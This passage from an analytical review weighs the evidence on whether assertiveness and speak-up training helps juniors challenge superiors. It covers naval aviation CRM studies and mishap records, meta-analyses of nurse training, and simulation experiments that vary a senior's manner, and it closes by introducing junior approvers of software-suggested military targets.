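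The respondents were also atypical. Nearly three quarters were attending the Navy's aviation safety school, and the rest were studying for a master's degree. Like the interns in Galway, those at the safety school probably knew the approved answer. The junior officers had all completed at least one tour as an aviator, so the sample excluded the newest crew members, who may find it hardest to contradict a commander.

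In O'Connor's comparison, aviators generally showed better attitudes than ship's officers on the same questionnaire, but ship's officers who had taken the maritime course did not differ significantly from those who had not. The course included one hour on communication and no session on assertiveness, so it was a poor test of whether teaching assertiveness changes attitudes. Since every aviator must take CRM, there were no untrained aviators to compare with.

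In a survey of 272 Navy divers that O'Connor and colleagues cite, junior divers reported more willingness to speak up than senior divers did. This is odd if rank keeps juniors quiet, unless their answers were a poor guide to what they do on a dive.

The aviators' views on stress were less encouraging. They tended to think they were as effective in an emergency as in normal flight, although they did not believe this of others. An aircraft commander who thinks emergencies do not make them less effective has less reason to listen when a junior crew member says something is wrong.

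### The study of 42 student aviators

O'Connor and colleagues count five earlier studies of naval aviators that measured behaviour, all of which reported more CRM behaviours immediately after training. One of the more encouraging results comes from Stout, Salas and Fowlkes (1997), in *Enhancing teamwork in complex environments through team training*. They designed a course around specific team competencies (knowledge, skills and attitudes) and gave it to 42 male aviators still in training. They evaluated it with several kinds of measure and reported "strong support" for its effect on these competencies.

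The abstract does not list the scored behaviours or give the size of the improvement. The medical database MEDLINE indexes the article under "Assertiveness", among other terms, so assertiveness was probably one of its topics, but the researchers may not have scored it separately.

*The role of trainee knowledge structures in aviation team environments* (Stout, Salas and Kraiger, 1997) may describe the same training. O'Connor and colleagues say that its student aviators had five hours of training on CRM, communication and assertiveness. The training improved their knowledge structures, the way they organised and connected what they had learned, and this was consistent with their performance results.

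At least one of these studies therefore included assertiveness in its training. It is much less certain that trainees became more willing to contradict a superior, because a general teamwork score can rise when people share more information and acknowledge each other's messages, even if nobody objects.

The small sample also makes the size of any benefit uncertain. If half of the 42 aviators served as a comparison group, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.86 standard deviations or larger. A study this small tends to overstate any effect it finds, because only unusually large differences reach significance. Researchers also designed the course carefully and tested students soon afterwards, so the result is better evidence of what such training can do than of what it achieves in ordinary squadrons, where the course is compulsory, annual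 and taught in 48 versions, one for each type of aircraft.

### Eleven years of mishaps

O'Connor and colleagues obtained records of 238 "class A" mishaps from fiscal years 1997 to 2007. Class A mishaps destroy the aircraft, cause more than a million dollars of damage, or kill or permanently disable someone. Of the 238, 140 involved tactical jets and 98 involved helicopters. Investigators had found at least one CRM failure in 164 of the mishaps (69%).

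The researchers then tested whether the yearly mishap numbers varied more than chance would explain. They calculated how many mishaps to expect each year from the hours flown and the average rate per flight hour over the 11 years. They then simulated 10,000 sets of yearly numbers, assuming the underlying rate never changed. If the real numbers had been more spread out than 95% of the simulated sets, the researchers would have concluded that the rate had changed.

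None of the differences in mishap rates was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. For jets, the p-value was 0.63 for all mishaps and 0.22 for those involving a crew resource management (CRM) failure. For helicopters, the values were 0.11 and 0.09. O'Connor and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that the training affects the mishap rate.

This conclusion is correct but easy to misread, because the test did not compare trained aviators with untrained ones. The Navy had been teaching CRM for about a decade before the first year in the data. The mishap rate from 1997 to 2007 would have been flat whether the course had been preventing a third of all mishaps since 1990 or had never prevented any. The test could only detect a change during those years, for example from the 1999 update of the curriculum or the adaptation of the course for jets. Even a significant result would not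 have shown whether the rate had gone up or down.

The test could also easily have missed such a change, because there were only about seven helicopter mishaps with a CRM failure each year. If their rate had fallen steadily by half over the 11 years, a test like this would have detected the fall only about one time in five.

O'Connor and colleagues left out large transport and surveillance aircraft because they so rarely have mishaps. Those aircraft have the largest crews (11 people on the P-3 Orion), so they offer the most opportunities for a junior to challenge a commander. Many tactical jets, by contrast, have one seat. If the pilot ignores a warning from another aircraft, nobody on board can take the controls.

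### Why a rare outcome can hide a real effect

Serious accidents are rare, so chance strongly affects their number. With an average of 15 mishaps a year that involve a CRM failure, chance alone could produce anywhere from about 8 to 22 in a single year. That variation can easily hide a useful reduction.

The next table shows how many years of records the Navy would need to detect a reduction. It assumes that the Navy could compare a period without training to an equally long period with training, and that nothing else changed. The calculation starts from the 1997–2007 average and requires an 80% chance of a significant result.

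| True reduction in mishaps with a CRM failure | Mishaps per year, without and with training | Years of records needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.9 and 13.4 | about 100 |
| 25% | 14.9 and 11.2 | about 15 |
| 50% | 14.9 and 7.5 | about 3 |

Assertiveness training alone could probably not achieve even a 25% reduction, because "CRM failure" covers poor decisions, lost situation awareness and muddled planning as well as a junior's silence. If one in five CRM-failure mishaps, or about three a year, happened because a junior did not challenge a senior firmly enough, and training prevented a quarter of those, it would save a crew or an aircraft in three years out of four. That would more than justify a short annual course. But total mishaps would fall by only about 3%, and the Navy would need nearly 600 years of records on each side of the comparison to detect the change.

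Accidents also have many causes, and aircrews do not always expect the ones that investigators find. In *A human systems integration perspective to evaluating Naval Aviation mishaps*, Cowan (2009) reports that the leading causes of naval mishaps from 2000 to 2008 were skill-based errors and problems with coordination, communication and planning. Aircrews surveyed in 2008 thought that workload, lack of proficiency, complacency and burnout were the most likely causes of future mishaps. A good course on speaking up could reduce one cause of accidents while longer deployments made another worse.

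### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate training

Comparing the years before and after the Navy introduced CRM would avoid one weakness of the 2012 analysis, but earlier studies that tried this reached different conclusions. O'Connor and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Alkov and Gaynor that found fewer mishaps from aircrew error, and a 1999 study by Wiegmann and Shappell that concluded CRM had made no difference. Wiegmann and Shappell relied on the share of mishaps that involved a CRM failure, and that share has since risen further.

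| Period | All mishaps studied | Tactical jets | Helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 45% | not given | not given |
| 1990–1996 | 56% | 47% | 80% |
| 1997–2007 | 69% | 63% | 78% |

The share of mishaps that involve a CRM failure can rise even if training did not make crews worse, because it also depends on how many other mishaps occur. If 56 of 100 mishaps involve a CRM failure and better maintenance cuts the other 44 to 25, the share rises to 69% although crews are making no more of these errors than before. Investigators may also have become more likely to look for CRM failures once the Navy was teaching the subject, and O'Connor notes that researchers have questioned how reliably the Navy codes the causes of mishaps.

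The accident rate can change for reasons unrelated to the course. O'Connor and colleagues point to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which changed the kind of training flights crews made, and to new aircraft that pilots had to learn to fly. The fixed threshold of a million dollars may also have mattered, since repairs become more expensive over time, so an accident that fell below the threshold in 1997 could have exceeded it in 2007.

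Timing can also make safety training look effective, because organisations often introduce it after a bad year. If mishaps average 15 a year, the worst of 11 years would typically have about 21. The next year would average 15 again, a fall of nearly 30%, even if the new course did nothing. O'Connor mentions a shipping evaluation by Byrdorf in which casualties fell from one per 30 ship-years to one per 90 over four years of training. That fall could be a real benefit, or partly a recovery from some bad years.

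A control group would solve most of these problems, but O'Connor and colleagues judged that senior officers would never agree to withhold training from some squadrons, and that doing so would be unethical because other research supports CRM. When the Navy revises the course, it could instead introduce the new version in squadrons in random order and use those still waiting as the comparison group. That would separate the effect of the revision from the effects of wars and new aircraft, but there would still be too few mishaps to show a modest benefit.

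O'Connor and colleagues recommend scoring behaviour instead, with a common checklist such as NOTECHS, which European airlines use to assess pilots' teamwork and decisions. Instructors already watch every naval aviator once a year, so the Navy could collect thousands of scores a year, compared with about 22 mishaps. But instructors would sometimes have to stage a commander's error to see whether juniors challenge it, because a competent commander gives them nothing to object to.

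## What the meta-analyses find when the studies are pooled

Small trials and accident records can miss a useful effect of training, so researchers also pool studies. In a meta-analysis, they collect the studies that meet criteria set in advance, convert their results to standardised mean differences, and average them, giving more weight to the more precise studies.

The pooled results only partly support the common view that training improves attitudes more reliably than behaviour or outcomes. Evidence that training helps patients is thin, as that view implies. But no pooled analysis clearly shows that training improves attitudes more than behaviour, and in one the effect on behaviour is several times larger than the effect on attitudes.

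Two of the analyses concern CRM as a whole. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations of CRM courses. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 evaluations, published between 1985 and 2013, of similar courses in acute care. *Saving lives* (Hughes, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) covered healthcare team training more broadly. Only *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) is about speaking up itself. It pooled nine studies with 804 nurses and nursing students.

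| Analysis | Attitudes | Behaviour | Results for patients or the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and colleagues, 2008 | Large effect | Large effect | No estimate |
| O’Dea and colleagues, 2014 | 0.22 | 1.25 | Too little evidence |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2016 | Learning improved | Transfer improved | Results improved |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Accounts differ | 0.58 | No estimate |

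For Hughes and colleagues, the effects on reactions, learning, transfer and results ranged from 0.37 to 0.89.

### Attitudes and behaviour after CRM courses

An effect size can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen trained person scores higher than a randomly chosen untrained one. If training does nothing, that chance is 50%. O'Dea and colleagues found effects of 0.22 for attitudes and 1.25 for behaviour, which correspond to 56% and 81% if scores follow a bell curve. The effect on knowledge was 1.05, close to the effect on behaviour.

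The 2008 analysis by O'Connor and colleagues found a large effect on attitudes, so the two analyses differ sharply on that point, although Paul O'Connor worked on both. Healthcare staff may have less room to improve on a questionnaire. The anaesthesia teams in the hygiene experiment, for example, were already confident before training, whereas pilots on the early airline courses may have started out more sceptical. This is a guess, because the two analyses also drew on different studies with different questionnaires, which could also explain the difference.

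An effect of 1.25 on behaviour is hard to believe for speaking up in particular. The Boston and maternity-ward trials each had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect that large, and neither found a significant overall difference.

The most likely explanation is that CRM training covers several skills, so its behaviour scores can rise even if nobody challenges a superior. Suppose that observers score seven skills and average them, that the skills correlate with each other at 0.5, and that a course improves six of them by half a standard deviation and does nothing for assertiveness. The average would still rise by 0.57 standard deviations, which looks like a respectable effect on behaviour, even though juniors would be no more assertive with their superiors.

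The same caution applies to attitudes, because a teamwork questionnaire includes many statements unrelated to contradicting a senior, and a small average effect could hide a larger change in the few that are related. The CRM analyses are therefore poor evidence for or against graded assertiveness training. They do count against the idea that training changes people's beliefs about teamwork more easily than how they work together.

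### Nine studies of nurses

Chen and colleagues' meta-analysis comes closest to this question, because every study they pooled taught nurses or nursing students to speak up about medical errors. Trained participants scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on speaking-up behaviour than control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.03). At that difference, a randomly chosen trained participant would outscore a randomly chosen control participant about 66% of the time, with 54% and 77% at the ends of the interval.

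In the maternity-ward trial, nurses without the course averaged 1.65 out of 5 on the Advocacy-Inquiry Scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. A gain of 0.58 standard deviations, a medium effect by convention, would raise that average to about 2.2, which is just past an oblique remark and well short of a plain objection.

If chance differences between participants were the only source of uncertainty, 804 people would give an interval from about 0.44 to 0.72. The actual interval is much wider, and on the same assumption would imply only about 80 people. Perhaps not all nine studies measured behaviour, but it seems unlikely that so few people contributed. More probably, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain.

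Chen and colleagues allowed for this with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from course to course and estimates the average. The interval is for that average, not for any particular course. If five of the studies, with 90 people each, produced the estimate, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 around the average. Roughly one course in ten would make speaking up worse, and one in ten would have more than double the average effect. A hospital can't tell from the pooled figure which kind of course it is choosing.

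The results for attitudes and confidence are less clear. AHRQ's summary of Chen and colleagues states that training significantly improved nurses' behaviour but not their attitude or confidence, while the paper's own abstract states that attitudes and confidence "varied markedly between pretest and posttest". These statements can both be true if nurses felt more confident after a course than before it but ended up at much the same level as nurses in the control groups. Contrary to the common claim, behaviour is the only outcome for which the abstract reports an advantage over a control group.

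### From 38% to 78%

The most quotable result in the analysis is that nurses spoke up about medical errors 38% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. It is also one of the weakest because, like the first study of anaesthesia trainees, it compares people before and after a course without a control group.

By the usual conversion from odds, a rise from 38% to 78% equals about 0.97 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 in the studies with control groups. Starting from 38%, a gain of 0.58 standard deviations would give a little over 60%. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different studies, but it suggests that something other than training produced a substantial part of the rise.

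*Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety* (2025), a trial of a virtual-reality programme for nursing students, shows how gains reported without a control group can overstate a programme's effect. The 28 students who took the programme raised their average speaking-up score from 16.43 to 19.46, a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations. The 28 students in the control group also improved, from 16.82 to 18.25, which is nearly half as much, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.108). The control group gained more confidence in clinical decisions than the trained group did.

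The students' behaviour in the virtual scenarios was less impressive than their scores. Of the 28 in the programme, 23 did not speak up at all in one scenario, and 24 did not in another. Among the low- and medium-difficulty scenarios with published counts, even the one where they did best had seven students who kept quiet and five who spoke up inadequately. A pooled analysis that used only this trial's average score would miss these failures to speak up.

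### What counts as behaviour

Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses*, searched English and Korean databases and reviewed 21 studies published between 1981 and 2020. They sorted the outcomes by Kirkpatrick's levels and found that all 21 studies measured learning, but only two measured behaviour.

This seems to clash with Chen and colleagues, who had enough studies to pool an effect on behaviour. The likely reason is that the two reviews define behaviour differently. Lee and colleagues followed Kirkpatrick, who uses the word to mean conduct back at work. Chen and colleagues' "speaking-up behaviours" probably include simulation scores, and perhaps nurses' own reports of how they behave.

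*The impact of the learner role in healthcare simulation-based education* (2026) shows how much the sorting of results can matter. One of its 15 studies reported that trainees had transferred their skills to practice. The reviewers reclassified this result as an attitude because the trainees had only said they believed the training was useful. That left no study in the review with evidence of changed behaviour at work. Another reviewer could have kept the original classification and reported that simulation changes practice.

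So whether the common claim is true depends partly on what counts as behaviour. The pooled evidence shows a gain in tests soon after the course that is probably real and of moderate size, but hardly anyone has measured what nurses do on ordinary shifts months later. O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether CRM training has any long-term effect. The maternity-ward trial tested nurses at work without their knowledge, and its estimate of 0.38 was smaller than the pooled 0.58, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

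More recent reviews suggest that the balance has not changed much. In *Simulation-enhanced interprofessional education in surgery* (2026), 32 of 68 studies measured only participants' views of the training, and 12 measured workplace behaviour. Most studies reported benefits, including more speaking up and more open disagreement. In *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* (2026), seven of the eight studies that measured knowledge, and four of the five that measured attitudes to teamwork and safety, compared people before and after a course without a control group. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low to moderate.

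These counts may also explain why people think attitudes improve more reliably than behaviour at work. So few studies measure that behaviour that a few null results stand out, which reflects the amount of evidence rather than the size of the effect.

### Studies outside the pool

A meta-analysis can average only the results that researchers publish and report properly, so a study that reports only that scores "improved" is left out. O'Connor and colleagues ended their 2008 analysis by urging evaluators to be more rigorous about the data they include, so that others could calculate effect sizes.

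Pooling can leave out many participants. Chen and colleagues' systematic review covered 11 studies with 1,299 participants, but their meta-analysis covered only nine, with 804. The two missing studies must have had 495 participants between them, an average of nearly 250 each, compared with 89 in the nine that were pooled. Large studies usually give the most precise estimates, so losing these two matters more than their number suggests. Small studies also tend to report larger effects, though the two missing studies did not necessarily find smaller ones.

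Part of the reason is publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than null ones. Researchers also often evaluate courses they designed and taught themselves, which gives them another reason to favor positive results. Suppose a course really improves speaking up by only 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 35 people in each group. About 13% of the trials will show a significant benefit. If journals publish only those, the average published effect will be about 0.59, almost exactly the figure Chen and colleagues found.

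That is an extreme case. If one in ten of the other trials also reached print, the published average would be 0.41, and if half did, it would be about 0.25. Some null results on speaking up do get published, including those from the Boston and maternity-ward trials. The true average is probably somewhat below 0.58, but we can't tell from the published figures by how much.

Pooling cannot fix weak study designs either. Averaging small studies tends to cancel out their random errors, but not a bias that pushes every study the same way. If most trainees can guess that the staged error is a test of whether they will speak up, pooling a thousand of them will make the estimate more precise, but it will still mostly reflect how people behave when they have guessed.

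### Course length and feedback

According to AHRQ's summary, Chen and colleagues concluded that structured content, a mix of teaching methods and enough training time were critical to significant improvement. This is the best support from pooled studies for the view that the Boston workshop failed because it lasted only 50 minutes. Most of the programmes Lee and colleagues reviewed were longer than that, since 19 of the 21 studies used the traditional format of several sessions of lectures and practice.

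Comparisons like this are weaker evidence than the trials themselves, because researchers allocate people at random within a trial but don't allocate course lengths at random across trials. A hospital that pays for a three-day course may also have managers who welcome challenges, and the nurses who can attend it may be keener. With nine studies, two or three unusual ones could create the pattern.

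Hughes and colleagues pooled a broader set of studies and reached a different conclusion. Team training worked about equally well whatever the teaching strategy, the mix of trainees or the workplace, except that programmes with feedback had a weaker effect. This is hard to reconcile with the 1996 student experiment, in which only practice with feedback changed behaviour.

The 1996 result is better evidence about cause, because the researchers assigned students to the two kinds of training. In the pooled comparison, programmes with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, instructors who give feedback have to watch trainees perform, so they may also be more likely to score behaviour strictly instead of handing out a questionnaire, and a stricter measure could make the course look worse. Feedback in busy hospitals may also often be poor, or criticism in front of colleagues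 may make people more cautious. The pooled finding is a reason to examine how instructors give feedback, but it is too indirect to justify leaving feedback out.

### Effects on patients

Omura, Maguire and Levett-Jones (2017), in *The effectiveness of assertiveness communication training programs for healthcare professionals and students*, concluded that the training works for nurses and medical trainees, but none of the studies they reviewed tested its direct impact on clinical outcomes. *Assertiveness in Nursing* (2025), a later review, points out that they had only eight studies. Lee and colleagues also found no study that measured patient outcomes. The one study in their review that measured results at the fourth of Kirkpatrick's levels concerned the nurses themselves.

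Researchers have not studied whether teaching nurses the CUS phrases prevents harm, partly because the harm is rare and has many causes, as in the naval mishap records. The lack of evidence therefore does not show that the training fails to prevent it.

The reviews of CRM and team training conflict. O’Dea and colleagues found too little evidence of an effect on clinical care. *Does crew resource management training work?* had reached much the same conclusion about safety across aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power, as had an earlier review in 2001. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found that healthcare team training improved results as well as learning and transfer. Their smallest effect at any level was 0.37, between small and medium.

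The difference probably comes partly from scope. Hughes and colleagues included many kinds of team training, and the results level can cover both how well an organisation runs and what happens to patients. Their pooled data also fitted a model in which training improves learning, learning improves transfer and transfer improves results. This makes it more plausible that better teamwork is what helps patients, but it cannot establish the order of events, because an organisation that is already improving for other reasons may score well at every level.

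Their result therefore gives some reason to expect benefits from a full programme of team training, but it provides very little evidence about a script taught alone. Teams could harm fewer patients by holding better briefings and doing more careful handovers, even if no junior ever contradicted a senior.

Averages of juniors' scores also cannot measure patients' outcomes, which depend partly on how superiors respond. Suppose that training raises the share of errors that nurses challenge from 38% to 60%. If superiors act on half of the challenges, the share of errors that someone corrects rises from 19% to 30%. If they act on one in five, it rises from about 8% to 12%, and most of the training's benefit is lost because superiors don't act on the challenges.

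## Experiments that change the superior's behaviour

Whether a junior speaks up, and whether it does any good, also depends on the superior. Long, Jowsey and colleagues point out in *The flip side of speaking up* that the power to change the course of events rests with the people in charge, although research has concentrated on helping subordinates to speak. A few experiments instead vary how the senior behaves, without teaching the juniors anything about speaking up.

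### An encouraging surgeon and a discouraging one

Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, used a simulator to teach 55 medical students two steps of keyhole surgery, burning the tissue to seal the blood vessels and then cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated removal of a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 students, chosen at random, with remarks such as "Your opinion is important." He told the other 27 things such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise the same, and at one point he told each student to cut without burning.

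Among the encouraged students, 23 (82%) spoke up, compared with eight (30%) of the discouraged students. That gap is about 1.3 standard deviations by the usual conversion from odds, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.0. The pooled effect of speaking-up courses for nurses was 0.58.

The comparison with training exaggerates the effect of the surgeon's manner, because a course is usually compared with no course, while this experiment compared encouragement with discouragement. It had no group whose surgeon expressed no view about questions. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues conclude that a discouraging environment makes trainees speak up less, but the results would look the same if only encouragement had an effect. If most of the difference came from the discouraging remarks, a hospital whose surgeons are already neutral would gain little by making them more encouraging.

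The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. A student who asked "Shouldn't we burn first?" and then obeyed counted as a failure. The experiment therefore measured obedience as well as speech, and the discouraging script may have silenced fewer students than the 30% figure implies. This outcome is closer to a veto than most in this field because the student was the one who had to cut, although the surgeon could still have done it himself.

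### A strict consultant in an airway emergency

Friedman and colleagues found a less clear result in 2015 when they varied a consultant's manner. They put 34 anaesthesia trainees through a simulated airway crisis in which a confederate consultant made clearly wrong decisions, giving each trainee four opportunities to challenge. The consultant was randomly either strict and exclusive or open and inclusive. The median of the trainees' best scores on the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the inclusive one (p = 0.06). The typical trainee in either group therefore did little more than state a concern or ask a question.

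The p-value of 0.06 in the experiment by Friedman and colleagues is weak support for the suggestion, in AHRQ's summary, that other interventions are needed. With about 17 trainees in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about one standard deviation, and the observed difference favoured the inclusive consultant. At least one trainee with the strict consultant scored 1, meaning silence at all four opportunities, and none scored above 5. With the inclusive consultant, none scored below 2.5 and at least one reached 6, the level for taking over. As in the Singapore trial, using each trainee's best score also tends to hide differences.

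In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013) changed the atmosphere of the whole operating team instead of one person's manner. A supervisor ordered anaesthesia trainees to transfuse blood to a patient who, for religious reasons, had refused it under any circumstances. Most trainees complied, and even when the team was deliberately non-hierarchical, most did not question the order.

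### Half of the teams followed a wrong drug order

In *Errors During Resuscitation* (2017), Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues had 48 paediatric teams treat a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heart rhythm that had not responded to treatment. Partway through, a confederate playing a senior physician came in and ordered procainamide, a drug that steadies the heartbeat, in the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Half of the teams (24) followed the order.

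The abstract does not state how many teams challenged the physician, but it reports that teams with weaker challenges were much more likely to follow the order (P < 0.0001). This is among the better evidence that a good challenge goes with a better outcome. It doesn't prove that the challenge prevented the error, because a team that knew the correct dose would be more likely both to object and to withhold the drug.

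Teams also followed the order more often when the physician's manner was more hierarchical (P < 0.05). The researchers rated the manner from video recordings, on a scale they had devised, rather than assigning it at random. The direction of cause is therefore uncertain, because an actor may seem more commanding when everybody does what he says. The rate of following the order also differed between hospitals, which could reflect their cultures, their staff's knowledge of the drug, or different actors if each site used its own.

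### Why the results differ

The results of the two experiments that randomised one senior's manner differ less than their headlines suggest. A rough conversion from Friedman and colleagues' p-value gives an improvement in challenges of about 0.65 standard deviations with the inclusive consultant, and an interval from about zero to 1.3. The interval for the medical students was 0.6 to 2.0. The intervals overlap, and two studies this small would differ by that much by chance about one time in six. The transfusion experiment is harder to reconcile with the students' results, because most trainees obeyed even in the friendlier team.

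| Experiment | Juniors | What differed | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barzallo Salazar and colleagues | Medical students | Remarks inviting or forbidding questions | Cutting without burning | 82% and 30% spoke up |
| Friedman and colleagues | Anaesthesia trainees | Inclusive or strict manner | Wrong decisions in an airway crisis | Median best score 3.5 and 3.0 |
| Sydor and colleagues | Anaesthesia trainees | Non-hierarchical or hierarchical team | Transfusing a patient who had refused blood | Most obeyed; no significant difference |
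| Delaloye and colleagues | Paediatric teams | Physician's manner, rated and not assigned | Wrong dose and method for a drug | 50% followed the order |

The most important difference between the designs is probably how the actors played the senior. The discouraging surgeon told students to save their questions, so a student who spoke up had to disobey that instruction as well as challenge him. The encouraging surgeon had just said that the student's opinion counted. The other experiments varied how strict or open the senior or the team seemed, and a trainee might not take a pleasant manner as permission to object. A hospital that wants to copy the successful version should therefore probably teach seniors to invite challenges explicitly, not just to be pleasant.

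Trainees in the airway crisis challenged poorly whatever the consultant was like, so serious danger alone was not enough to overcome their reluctance. An emergency may make people more likely to defer to whoever is in charge, and it leaves them less time to notice that the consultant seems approachable. The surgical error was also unusually easy to recognise, because the students had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke.

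Another possible explanation is that residents' earlier exposure to hierarchy outweighed one consultant's behaviour. Pattni and colleagues, including Friedman, suggest this in a review of 31 studies from operating theatres. The review is included in *Sir Robert Francis’ Response to Direction 5 Questions & Associated Documentation* (Francis, 2025), which is evidence to the Scottish Hospitals Inquiry about staff who raise concerns. On this account, students respond to the surgeon in front of them because they have little other experience to guide them, while residents already have firm expectations of how consultants react.

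This is plausible, but the review also describes a British simulation in which second-year trainees challenged a consultant faster and more effectively than first-years did. Experience therefore seems to make trainees better at challenging, at least early on, even if it also makes them less responsive to a superior's friendliness. None of these studies tried the same two scripts on both students and residents, which would test this directly.

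### Expected reprisal and expected futility

If residents do bring expectations with them, the two that matter most are that speaking up will bring reprisal and that it will change nothing. Alingh, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2018), in *Speaking up about patient safety concerns*, frame the question for nurses as whether speaking up is safe and whether it is worthwhile, and they describe the direct supervisor as an important influence on both.

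Francis led an independent review of how the UK's National Health Service (NHS) treats staff who raise concerns. According to material submitted with Francis's evidence, the two main barriers to speaking up were fear of harming one's career and the belief that nobody would act on the concern. Some staff who raised serious concerns had faced disciplinary action. In a survey of surgical interns and residents at six US hospitals, respondents most often said that two things would help: evidence that speaking up leads to meaningful change, which addresses the belief that nobody will act, and a way to report anonymously, which addresses the fear of reprisal.

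The two fears also compound each other. Suppose a junior values preventing an error at 10 points and rates the likely unpleasantness of a challenge at 1 point. If the junior expects the senior to listen three times in ten, the expected benefit is 3 points, which outweighs the unpleasantness. If the junior expects the senior to listen one time in twenty, the expected benefit is half a point, which does not. The same junior with the same script would therefore challenge the first senior but not the second. Real juniors don't do this arithmetic, but the example shows why a script may change little if it leaves both expectations unchanged.

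Such expectations can form within a single conversation. The review cites a survey in which American and Japanese residents' willingness to speak up a second time depended on how the senior responded to the first challenge. This is awkward for the two-challenge rule, because the second challenge is most needed when the first has gone badly.

Some reluctance to speak up may come from habit rather than from weighing up the consequences. In another study that the review describes, 48 operating-theatre nurses found it about as difficult to speak up to a virtual surgeon as to one played by a human actor, even though a computer character cannot retaliate. This evidence is limited, because an actor in a simulation cannot retaliate either.

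### Where training sits among the causes

van Dongen, Guldenmund and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of influencing factors of speaking-up behaviour in hospitals*, sorted the factors that researchers have linked to speaking up into four groups. Of the 45 articles they reviewed, 29 (64%) covered individual factors, 26 (58%) organisational ones, 21 (47%) relational ones and 19 (42%) contextual ones. A course for juniors works mainly on the individual, and perhaps slightly on relationships if the whole team attends.

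These percentages measure how often researchers studied each factor, not how strongly it affects behaviour. A factor that appears in 64% of the articles could matter less than one that appears in 42%. The average article covered just over two groups, which supports the reviewers' view that the factors interact. However, a hospital can't use their classification to decide how to split its budget between training juniors and changing how seniors behave.

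In their review of 14 programmes, O'Donovan and McAuliffe recommend visible support from leaders and action by the organisation as well as the team. But the review cannot show whether involving leaders makes a course more effective, because none of the programmes, as they describe them, compared the same course with and without leaders' involvement. Leaders took part in some programmes that worked and in some that did not, including the Galway course, in which senior doctors appeared on film.

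One study in their review shows how an organisation can limit the effect of good leadership. O'Leary ran meetings with two new project teams in the same supportive style. One team came to feel safe sharing knowledge and power, and the other never fully did. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that the successful team had a stable core of members and worked where people were used to making decisions together. Two teams are weak evidence, but as with the anaesthesia trainees, a pleasant leader was not enough by itself.

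It is also hard to tell whether an organisation has become more open. After the course that left 78% of participants feeling better able to question authority, the number of near misses and serious events that needed a formal investigation fell markedly. Under another programme, reports of unprofessional behaviour rose over three years. O'Donovan and McAuliffe count both changes as improvements, and they may be right. But organisations often learn of near misses only when staff report them, so a fall could also mean that staff had stopped reporting them.

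### Seniors who miss a hint

A superior can also defeat a challenge by failing to recognise it. Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024, *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*) asked 13 obstetricians to make five planned errors or lapses each in a simulated emergency, without being openly rude. The residents, nurses, midwives and family doctors working with them did not know that the mistakes were deliberate. Very few challenged the obstetricians directly. Some accepted the errors, and others hinted, for example by asking a question or stating a fact about the patient's condition. The obstetricians expected clear objections and were unsettled by their absence. They realised only in the discussion afterwards that many of the hints had been meant as challenges.

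Both sides said they preferred hints, partly because an open disagreement might frighten a patient who is awake. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose teaching seniors to recognise and respond to indirect challenges. This would use warnings juniors already give, without requiring them to be brave. But some participants admitted that a tired or distracted leader may miss a hint, as can happen in the cockpit, and that is when the team most needs the leader to hear it. The study didn't record patient outcomes, so it is better evidence of what staff prefer than of what is safe.

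### What a junior can do alone

A defender of training can fairly reply that juniors cannot act on this advice, because they do not choose their superiors and a trainee on a night shift cannot make the consultant more approachable. A script may be the only thing the trainee can use, and it can be used again on the next ward. The teaching trial by Friedman and colleagues shows that it can help. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia* makes a similar point, that juniors can learn the words and gestures that best catch a consultant's attention.

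Changing how real seniors behave is also much harder than changing an actor's lines. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues showed that a surgeon's manner affects whether juniors speak up, but they did not show that a course can make a discouraging surgeon encouraging. Kline argues in *Patient safety and speaking up* that silence, fear and a sense of futility remain widespread in the NHS despite years of inquiries, policies and specially appointed guardians for staff who speak up.

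This reply is strongest when the choice belongs to the junior. A hospital can do both, and can partly merge them, as the Calgary college seems to have done through its instructor. Francis also notes that a person's place in the hierarchy changes over a career, and he recommends training people to receive concerns as well as raise them.

The reply needs evidence that a script works with a discouraging superior, because the junior then has nothing else to rely on. If scripts help only when the senior is already willing to listen, they add least where the danger is greatest. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning juniors to receive a script or not, and to work with an encouraging or a discouraging senior. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the script's benefit between the two kinds of senior would take about 500 participants, roughly nine times as many as in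 the experiment with the surgeon.

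## Whether training could make a junior approver veto automated force

Some armed forces now use software to sift intelligence and suggest targets. In the simplest version, the software displays a possible target, a low-ranking officer confirms or rejects it, and a commander expects the answer in time to act. The approver is junior to the commander much as a first officer is junior to a captain, but the job differs in ways that affect whether speak-up training would help.

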